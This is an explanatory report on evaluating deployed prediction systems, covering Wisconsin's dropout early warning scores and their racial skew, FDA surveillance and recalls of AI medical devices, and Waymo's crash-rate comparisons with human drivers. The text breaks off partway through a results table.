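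The state calculated the scores from the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, along with the student's school and demographic details, including race and family income. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, staff could look up students in grades 6 to 9 on a state website and see a score from 0 to 100, a margin of error, a risk label, and separate ratings for attendance, behavior, mobility and tests. A score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time.

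A student's risk label was "high" if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, "low" if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and "moderate" otherwise. About 11% of students were high risk and 6% moderate. The state told schools to act immediately on high-risk students, but the help varied by school and could be counseling, tutoring or something else. Schools could also set their own threshold.

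### A good ranking with a racial skew

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) is the main evaluation of the system. It covers about 215,000 students in four cohorts who got scores in eighth grade and whose graduation outcomes were known. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. The AUROC was 0.80, somewhat below the earlier estimate of 0.86.

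The scores ranked students reasonably well, but they were too low, especially for white students. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white students scored around 35 and non-white students around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore reach white students before non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

*We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), by the technology news outlet The Markup, reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. The three-quarters figure must refer to predictions that a student would not graduate on time, since almost all low-risk students did graduate. It also makes the predictions seem less accurate than they were, because the state flagged students whose estimated chance of graduating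 was as high as 75%, so most flagged students would graduate even if every score were correct.

The findings about race can both be true, though they seem to conflict, if The Markup's error rate is the share of graduates who had been flagged. Here is an invented example.

| | White students | Non-white students |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 300 |
| Flagged but graduated | 35 | 180 |
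| All graduates | 950 | 830 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Share of graduates wrongly flagged | 4% | 22% |

Flags are correct more often for non-white students, but non-white graduates are about six times as likely as white graduates to have been flagged. Which problem matters more depends on what a flag does. If it brings help, the students harmed most are the non-white students whom schools passed over. If it mostly lowers teachers' expectations, the harm comes from false alarms. Two Black students who wrote for The Markup called the label unmotivating, although they had learned about the system only from a reporter.

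### Comparing students on either side of a cutoff

High-risk students graduated less often than moderate-risk students, but they were already more likely to drop out, so the gap doesn't show that the label hurt them. To estimate the label's effect, Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity at the cutoff of 78.5. Students scoring 78.4 and 78.6 are nearly alike, but only those at 78.4 are labeled high-risk. If graduation rates jump right at the cutoff, the label is the likely reason.

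Suppose a state has these results for four equally large groups of students. (The numbers are invented, and the scores include the margin of error.)

| Average score | Label | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| 75.5 | High risk | 84% |
| 77.5 | High risk | 86% |
| 79.5 | Moderate risk | 83% |
| 81.5 | Moderate risk | 85% |

On average, 85% of the high-risk students graduated, against 84% of the moderate-risk students. But the high-risk students had lower scores, so we would expect them to do worse without the label. On each side of the cutoff of 78.5, the graduation rate rises by 1 percentage point for each point of score. Extending the two lines to the cutoff gives 87% on the high-risk side and 82% on the moderate-risk side, so the estimated effect of the label is 5 percentage points.

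With real data, a regression fits both lines at once:

$$Y = \alpha + \tau D + \gamma(u - c) + \beta(u - c)D + \varepsilon$$

Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 if not, u is the score plus its margin of error, and c is the cutoff. D is 1 for students below the cutoff and 0 for the others. The graduation rate just above the cutoff is α, the slope there is γ, and β is the difference in slope below the cutoff. The last term, ε, is whatever the lines don't explain. The jump τ is an estimate of

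$$E[Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid u = c]$$

which is the average difference between how students at the cutoff would do with each label. In the example, α is 82%, τ is 5 points, γ is 1 point and β is zero.

The regression uses only students within a chosen distance (the bandwidth) of the cutoff. A narrow bandwidth keeps the students similar but leaves fewer of them. Perdomo and colleagues' main estimates use a bandwidth of 1 point.

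| Change in label | Bandwidth | Students | Effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 0.5 points | 952 | +5.7 points | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

A 4.8-point increase would be a large benefit, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect or a small harm. By a standard calculation, a study would need about four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large.

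The first version of the paper, from April 2023, said of the warning system that there was "no evidence that it has led to improved graduation rates", which is easy to misread as evidence that the system failed. In the conference version, whose wording fits the numbers better, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) write that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but that they can't reliably rule out no benefit.

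### Can we trust the estimate?

The method assumes that graduation rates would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if everyone had the same label. That assumption fails if someone can manipulate the scores. For example, if counselors could push favored students below 78.5 to get them help, those students might do better because they had a counselor looking out for them. Manipulation would usually leave a cluster of students just below the cutoff, and Perdomo and colleagues found none. Manipulation would also have been hard, because the state calculated the scores from the previous year's records.

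Perdomo and colleagues also found only small differences in attendance, race, disability and family income between students on the two sides. Their check on bandwidth is less reassuring, because the estimate for the high-risk label falls by more than half between the narrowest bandwidth and the widest. Every interval includes zero, however, and they call their conclusions largely insensitive to bandwidth.

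Even a precise estimate would apply only to students near the cutoff. The 1,888 students in the main comparison are less than 1% of those in the study. A student with a score of 40 might benefit more because the need is greater, or less because teachers already know about the problem.

The estimate also measures the effect of the label, not of the whole system. Staff could see the scores, and a school that worked down the list by score would treat students at 78.4 and 78.6 the same way. The system could then help both students without any jump at the cutoff. But the jump exaggerates the benefit if counselors with fixed hours take time from moderate-risk students to help high-risk ones, because it then includes the harm to the moderate-risk students.

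Another problem is that login records from before 2018 no longer exist. The main analysis includes only students from districts that logged in to the website at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, about two-thirds of all districts. But the students in the study were in eighth grade between 2013-14 and 2016-17, and some of these districts may not have been looking at the scores when the students got their labels. If so, the estimate is too low for schools that did look.

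Perdomo and colleagues also ran a second test that doesn't depend on the cutoff. If the scores and labels changed what happened to students, knowing them should help predict graduation even for someone who already has all the data used to produce them. Adding them made almost no difference, as the AUROC was 0.863 with them and 0.862 without. However, the test needs similar students to get different scores by chance, and the only such variation came from the state's yearly retraining of the model. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that this variation may not be enough.

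Statewide graduation rates can't settle the question either. If the 4.8-point estimate applied to all high-risk students, the system would raise the state's rate by only about 0.5 points, which other changes could easily hide. After schools had been without the warnings for more than a year, the rate reached 92% in 2024-25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009-10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*.

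### From a warning to a benefit

An accurate warning doesn't help a student if nobody reads it, if teachers already knew the student was at risk, or if the school has no effective support to offer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that evaluators should treat a prediction tool as a change in policy and measure its effect on decisions and outcomes. The paper contrasts Wisconsin with Georgia State University, where an advising program that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomized trial. The trial shows that such a program can work, but it doesn't separate the effect of the predictions from that of the advising.

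Trials in schools are possible too. THE Journal's *Study* (2017) describes a controlled study of 73 schools with more than 37,000 students. After one year, an early warning system had reduced chronic absence and course failure, which come earlier than graduation and are easier to change.

The benefit may also depend on family income. Yusuf Canbolat used regression discontinuity to study another early warning system and found that attendance improved among flagged students from high-income families but not among those from low-income families (Education Week, 2024). Canbolat attributes this to poorer students more often missing school because they work or care for siblings, which a school can do less about. Indiana University's *Early Warning for Whom?* cautions that the findings come from a single district. In Wisconsin, the estimated effect of the high-risk label on students from low-income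 families was 2.8 points, but the interval, from −5 to 10.6, was too wide to show whether the same pattern held.

### Would school-level data do just as well?

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores to decide where to send help. They trained one model on facts about students' schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income, and another on those facts plus individual data. They tested both on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% whom each model rated most likely to drop out.

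| | School and district data only | Individual data added |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 68% | 61% |
| Average attendance | 91% | 88% |
| Male | 52.5% | 63% |

If some form of help raised any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates, because both groups have plenty of room to improve. The school-level model needs less data and is easier to understand. It also points toward remedies that apply to a whole school, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

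But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that help adds the same 5 points for everyone. If help instead prevented one in ten dropouts, the individual model would produce 39 extra graduates for every 1,000 students helped and the school-level model 32, so individual data would make the program about 22% more effective. The school-level model could also do better than the individual one. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the students it chooses, who have better attendance and test scores, may respond better to help.

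Data on individual students raised the AUROC by 0.08, more than four times the improvement Scotland's health service got from its new admission score. The April 2023 abstract described outcomes within a school as "essentially independent of individual student performance", which seems too strong given that gain.

Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that the school-level approach can miss struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test students were outside its high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. These students may go to schools where counselors have more time for them. But if a struggling school can tutor only 50 of its 500 students, a score that is the same for everyone doesn't help it choose which 50.

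### The dispute over individual prediction

The Wisconsin study is part of a wider debate about when governments should pay for individual predictions. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares improving predictions with helping more people and derives conditions under which each is worth more. In 2024, Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt published a mathematical model in which targeting individuals works better than targeting whole groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. Abebe and Hardt also worked on the Wisconsin study.

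In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) defend individual targeting with data on evictions in and around St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. They compared two ways of sending outreach workers to tell tenants about available help: visiting every rental property in the worst neighborhoods, or visiting only properties flagged by a model. With a budget large enough to cover three whole neighborhoods in St. Louis County, and assuming that a visit cuts the risk of eviction by 30%, targeting was expected to prevent 67 evictions, compared with 12 for the neighborhood approach. Because the 30% is an assumption, the ratio between these numbers is more meaningful than the numbers themselves.

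The figures help explain the contrast with Wisconsin. In St. Louis County, about 25% of flagged properties had an eviction filing in the following three months, compared with 0.5% of the others, so visiting every door wastes most of the workers' time. In Wisconsin, 39% of the students chosen with individual data failed to graduate on time, compared with 32% of those chosen by school. Mashiat and colleagues also point out that Shirali's model leaves out travel costs and assumes that officials already know which people in a group need help least, though they accept that these assumptions can suit schools.

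Recent papers have mostly stopped giving one verdict for all programs. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, use a program's own data to estimate whether it would gain more from better predictions, more places or better help. They applied their method to job seekers in Germany and cash transfers in Ethiopia, and concluded that the answer depends on each program's current setup and constraints. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, add privacy to the comparison, since targeting whole groups requires less information about each person.

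### The state withdraws the warnings

Wisconsin's education department first defended the system, saying in a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin that it used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) reports that the department was considering changes by September 2023. The article also raises the problem that US civil rights law allows a government to use race only in a narrowly tailored way that serves a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts may be such an interest, but the state would have trouble defending the use of race in a system that it can't show prevents them.

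On October 12, 2023, the state removed the scores from its website. In a letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff" and did not mention accuracy, race or graduation rates. The notice was still on the department's website in August 2026.

Every district lost the scores on the same day, so no schools still had them to serve as a comparison group. The state could instead calculate scores for later students without showing them to anyone, and check whether graduation rates still jump at the old cutoff of 78.5. The jump should disappear if the label caused it. Students who started high school in 2024 will graduate in 2028 if they finish on time, but only about 500 students a year would be near the cutoff, so a clear answer would take many more years.

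## Surveillance of AI medical devices on the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors clinical software that counts as a medical device, under rules that cover products from hip implants to programs that read scans. The FDA's list of authorized devices that use AI has 1,357 entries, 78% of them in radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

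Nearly all of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker doesn't have to test the product on patients first, so there may be little evidence of how well it works in practice. Much of that evidence therefore has to come from post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of information about a product's safety and performance after it goes on sale.

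### From an event to a recall

In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, software that uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain. Another scan showed the first result was a false negative, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a procedure to examine the arteries directly. The case appears in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic study of the FDA's reports on AI devices.

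US rules require makers, importers and hospitals to report events like this one. A hospital must tell the maker about a serious injury, and must tell both the maker and the FDA about a death. The maker then has 30 days to send the FDA a report, or five working days if it must act quickly to prevent serious harm to the public. Makers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Individual doctors and patients can report problems but don't have to. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

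The maker also investigates the cause. If it finds a fault in the software, it may start a recall, which often means sending users a corrected version or a warning rather than removing the product. The FDA rates how dangerous the fault is and monitors the recall until the maker has dealt with the fault.

HeartFlow traced its false negative to an analyst's mistake, which gave it little reason to recall the software. Babic and colleagues conclude that "injury" was the wrong label for the report. That seems generous to the company, since the hospital still received a wrong result. Their stronger complaint is that there is very little oversight of what makers report, so regulators and researchers mostly have to trust a company's explanation.

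### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a home blood sugar meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but by the counts in its own table, the four most-reported types of product account for 82%.)

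The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a product is. Many of the reports on the blood sugar meter describe users' mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge. Both deaths in the data were of people who used the meter, but according to the reports, the meter was not to blame. A hospital monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone if it happened again.

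Many reports also lack basic details. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 30% left out the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22% had no date and 13% left out the occupation. Location is especially important for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another.

Some makers also combine many events into one report. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in *The BMJ* of these summary reports for all kinds of devices. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended the practice, but continued to allow it through exemptions it never made public. In 11% of the summary reports, the maker wrongly indicated only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

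The FDA is replacing MAUDE with a system that covers all the products it regulates. In March 2026, the FDA said device reports would move there by the end of May and appear in real time instead of quarterly. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old database in July. Faster publication will help people who look for clusters of similar reports, but it won't fill in details the reporter left out.

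### Why a decline in accuracy goes unreported

A decline in an AI device's accuracy is much harder to notice than a stopped infusion pump. Suppose a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans misses 10% of bleeds when it goes on sale. A hospital that treats 200 patients with bleeds a year should expect it to miss about 20 of them. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and the program starts to miss 15%, the hospital should expect about 30 missed bleeds a year.

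A radiologist who notices one of these misses can't tell whether it is one of the expected 20 or one of the extra 10. It looks like an error a person could make, and it isn't clearly a malfunction, because nobody promised that the program would find every bleed. The decline becomes visible only if someone counts the misses over many months and knows the correct diagnosis for each patient.

Babic and colleagues make the same point about calibration. If a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease and only 30 have it, the program is clearly wrong, but no report about a single patient would reveal that.

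The labels on the reports reflect the system's origins in hardware. In openFDA data for April to August 2026, the most common label was "failure to osseointegrate" (an implant did not bond with the bone), which appeared 172,790 times. There were 32,147 reports of breaks and 11,850 of software problems. The FDA does receive many reports of wrong outputs, since the second most common label, with 156,996 reports, was for incorrect or imprecise results or readings. Presumably most of these come from products such as blood sugar meters, where a second test can quickly show that a reading is wrong. Drift, by contrast, isn't an adverse event, and makers have no way to report it as one.

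A useless program may generate no reports at all. If doctors find that its warnings don't help, they will probably just ignore them.

Even a carefully completed report may not identify the AI model that produced the error. The standard form has boxes for model, lot and serial numbers, which are enough to trace a bad batch of hip implants. But software can change several times under the same model name, and the report may not include the version in use at the time.

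### The missing denominator

MAUDE also has no record of how often people use each device, so nobody can turn a count of reports into an error rate. The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors reported}$$

The FDA sees only the result. In this invented example, four programs that read scans each have 20 reports in a year.

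| Program | Scans read | Error rate | Wrong results | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 |
| B | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 |
| C | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| D | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

Program B is wrong ten times as often as program A, but hospitals use it a tenth as much. C and D could be the same program in two different years. Its error rate doubled, but staff had become used to its mistakes and reported only half as many of them, so the count stayed the same. Even knowing the number of scans would not reveal this decline. (Crash reports for automated cars also need a denominator, usually the miles driven.)

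Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a count of adverse event reports. In 2021, Acclarent added AI to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. By then, the device had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters counted at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events after the AI was added, and at least 10 injured people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

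Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25. If surgeons used the system eight or nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would be about the same as before. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and the publicity may have led to more reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. MAUDE data can't show whether the AI contributed to injuries. Knowing the number of operations with and without the AI features would help, and the company is best placed to estimate it.

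Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of the reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, or the people who filed them may not have known that AI was involved. At least 16 reports said Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed these reports and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

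### Evidence from recalls

Recalls are better evidence of a fault than reports, because the maker has accepted that something needs fixing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls.

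About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Lee and colleagues suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures. But part of the difference could be due to the age of the devices, since many AI products were new in 2024 and hadn't been on sale long enough to have a late recall.

After adjusting for other factors, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6), perhaps because investors press them to launch quickly. But large companies may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them. Recalls also have a selective labels problem, because a company that never checks its software won't find faults that call for a recall.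 The study also leaves out software updates that the maker didn't label as recalls, so a company can fix a fault without adding to its recall count.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorization.

| Public record of a clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
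|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference in recalls between devices with and without a clinical study is large, but it mostly disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, largely overlap. Ren and colleagues still stress the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls, seemingly more than their estimates support. Lee's result is more definite, so the link is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

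In Ren's data, makers recalled 12% of the devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2% of those that are software alone. Hardware adds parts that can break, but people may also notice broken parts more easily than wrong predictions. If so, the low recall rate for software is less reassuring than it looks.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for each device. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found nothing in either. The search matched devices by name, so it may have missed some reports, but makers probably often learned about faults in some other way. If so, someone watching only the public reports would have had no warning of about half of these recalls.

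### Updates approved in advance

A maker normally needs a new FDA application before it makes a significant change to a device. That gives the FDA control but can delay improvements, including corrections to a model that has become less accurate. A maker can instead describe future updates in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025.

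According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should have three parts. For the program that looks for bleeding on brain scans, they might be:

- planned changes: retraining the model on images from new kinds of scanner, with no change in its purpose
- methods: testing each new version on 2,000 scans that the developers did not use for training, and releasing it only if it finds at least 90% of bleeds without more false alarms than before
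- impact assessment: the risk that the program gets better on new scanners but worse on old ones, and how the tests would detect that

Under the plan, the maker can release a retrained version that finds 91% of bleeds and meets the other conditions, but not one that finds 88%. Teaching the program to find tumors would be outside the plan and need a new application.

This is much better than a silent update, because each change has to pass a test that the maker agreed to beforehand. A fixed minimum also keeps small declines from adding up. If the plan instead let each version be up to 1 percentage point worse than the last, five updates could lower the share of bleeds found from 90% to 85%, and every one of them would pass.

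In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, published by the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2025) argues that the FDA built its review system for physical devices and predictable software, and that it does not deal adequately with AI that keeps updating itself after deployment. Coleman also thinks that some problems take too long to appear for any test before sale to catch. A change control plan works best when the maker releases separate versions that it can test one at a time. If a model learned from every patient, the maker would have no obvious point at which to test it.

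The plans also cover only changes to the device. When the hospital's new scanner increased the misses from 20 to 30, the program stayed the same, so there was no update to test. To fill this gap, Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every three months about any substantial change in a model's training data or in how it is used. They also want makers to report how performance varies between groups of patients. They acknowledge that a maker may not know when a hospital's patients have changed, and the proposal would work only if hospitals shared their data.

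### The FDA asks how to measure performance

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public for "current, practical approaches to measuring and evaluating" AI devices in real use, including ways to detect drift. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) describes the request's main concern as whether devices stay safe and effective throughout their life cycle. The request followed a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisers, according to an FDA bulletin.

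The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) replied on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations. It warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may not have the staff or technology to manage complex AI systems, according to 24x7 Magazine's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. These hospitals may also have the greatest need to check these systems, if their patients differ from those in the maker's tests.

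Most of the work that followed in 2026 was further consultation and research. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with post-market monitoring as one of its topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

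The most concrete step is a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice, which ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced on December 3. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that it was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to track devices over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) notes that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. Repeated measurements at the same hospitals could provide the baseline and the denominator that MAUDE lacks. ECRI has also opened its voluntary reporting network to errors involving AI, but those reports will lack a denominator, as the FDA's do.

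The FDA may have trouble using better data if it gets them. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for testing these devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said that the agency was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product.

### Britain's rules

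Britain introduced stricter surveillance rules in June 2025. Makers must have a surveillance plan for each device and collect data on how it performs, instead of mainly waiting for complaints. They have 15 days to report most serious incidents, half the time the FDA usually allows. They must also look for trends, such as a significant rise in the frequency of less serious incidents.

For all but the lowest-risk devices, makers must also write regular safety reports that include sales and an estimate of how many people use the device. This provides a rough denominator, which MAUDE lacks. The reports still would not reveal the extra missed bleeds unless the maker also collected the correct diagnoses. The rules apply to all kinds of medical devices, and a maker could probably satisfy many of them by analyzing complaints carefully.

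### Software outside device regulation

None of this monitoring applies to software that isn't legally a medical device. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software, general wellness apps and some programs that help health professionals make decisions from the definition of a medical device. The last exclusion covers only programs that don't analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces, and that let the professional check the basis for their advice instead of relying on it. A program that lists treatment guidelines for a patient's condition would usually qualify, but one that finds bleeds on a scan would not.

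The boundary is less clear for risk scores inside electronic records. Hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model without FDA clearance. Models that hospitals build for their own patients are another disputed case. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks the government should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

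Federal rules for certified health records software also cover some of these tools. Babic and colleagues describe a requirement that the software include something like a nutrition label for its predictive tools, which could tell a hospital which patients' data the developer used to train and test a model. But a proposed federal rule would remove more than half of the certification requirements for records software, including some on clinical decision support, according to ECRI's *AI Resources*.

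## Automated cars compared with human drivers

Crash reports for automated cars also need a denominator, but it is easier to find than the one for medical devices. Police recorded crashes by human drivers on the same streets for decades before driverless taxis arrived, and public agencies estimate how many miles people drive there. Researchers can therefore build a baseline, which these studies call a benchmark, years after launch.

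Most of this research is about Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020. Companies must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, but not their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't work out the other companies' crash rates.

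### Why a crash count says little

Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes in 2023 that a person might have reported to the police, and 47 in 2024. Their yearly mileage rose faster, from 9.1 million to 40 million, so the rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles to 1.18. These figures come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US auto insurers.

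Crash rates can also mislead if the two groups of cars being compared drive on different roads. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined a manufacturer's claim that its more automated cars had a 43% lower crash rate. Adjusting for freeway driving reduced the difference to 10%.

The definition of a crash matters even more. Drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or about damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries. Waymo, by contrast, had to report almost any contact until June 2025. One report in the federal database describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

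Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Which Waymo reports count as crashes | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All driverless crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
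| Those a person would or might report | 64 | 1.3 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

All three rows describe the same driving. The middle row is the study's main result, a cautious choice because it includes every "maybe".

### How Waymo builds its baseline

Researchers at Waymo avoid most of these judgments by concentrating on more serious crashes. Their method, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, introduced and later papers extended, has five main steps:

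1. Choose outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments.
2. Take police records from the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets.
3. Count the vehicles in crashes and divide by the miles that people drove there.
4. Raise the injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the police never hear about.
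5. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

The third step counts crashed vehicles because Waymo's mileage doesn't include the miles driven by the cars it collides with. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous by comparison.

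The fourth step corrects for underreporting by dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, so 2 injury crashes per million miles becomes about 2.9. This correction is a national estimate, and underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo leaves the airbag and serious-injury figures uncorrected.

The fifth step comes from *Dynamic benchmarks*, which found matching by county too coarse. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They drive a fifth of their miles downtown, so their overall rate is 2.8. An automated taxi fleet drives 70% of its miles downtown and has 3 crashes per million miles. It looks slightly worse than human drivers, but human drivers with the same mix of streets would have a rate of 4.8.

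In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied an early version of the method to 7.1 million driverless miles through October 2023. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types.

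Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a baseline that doesn't depend on the police. They compared claims that other people made against Waymo's liability insurance with claims against human drivers from the same zip codes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes the results for 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent and injury claims 92% less frequent than for human drivers. Compared with people in newer cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims partly reflect who was at fault, so they measure something slightly different from crash records.

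### Results through June 2026

Waymo has since reported results for 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
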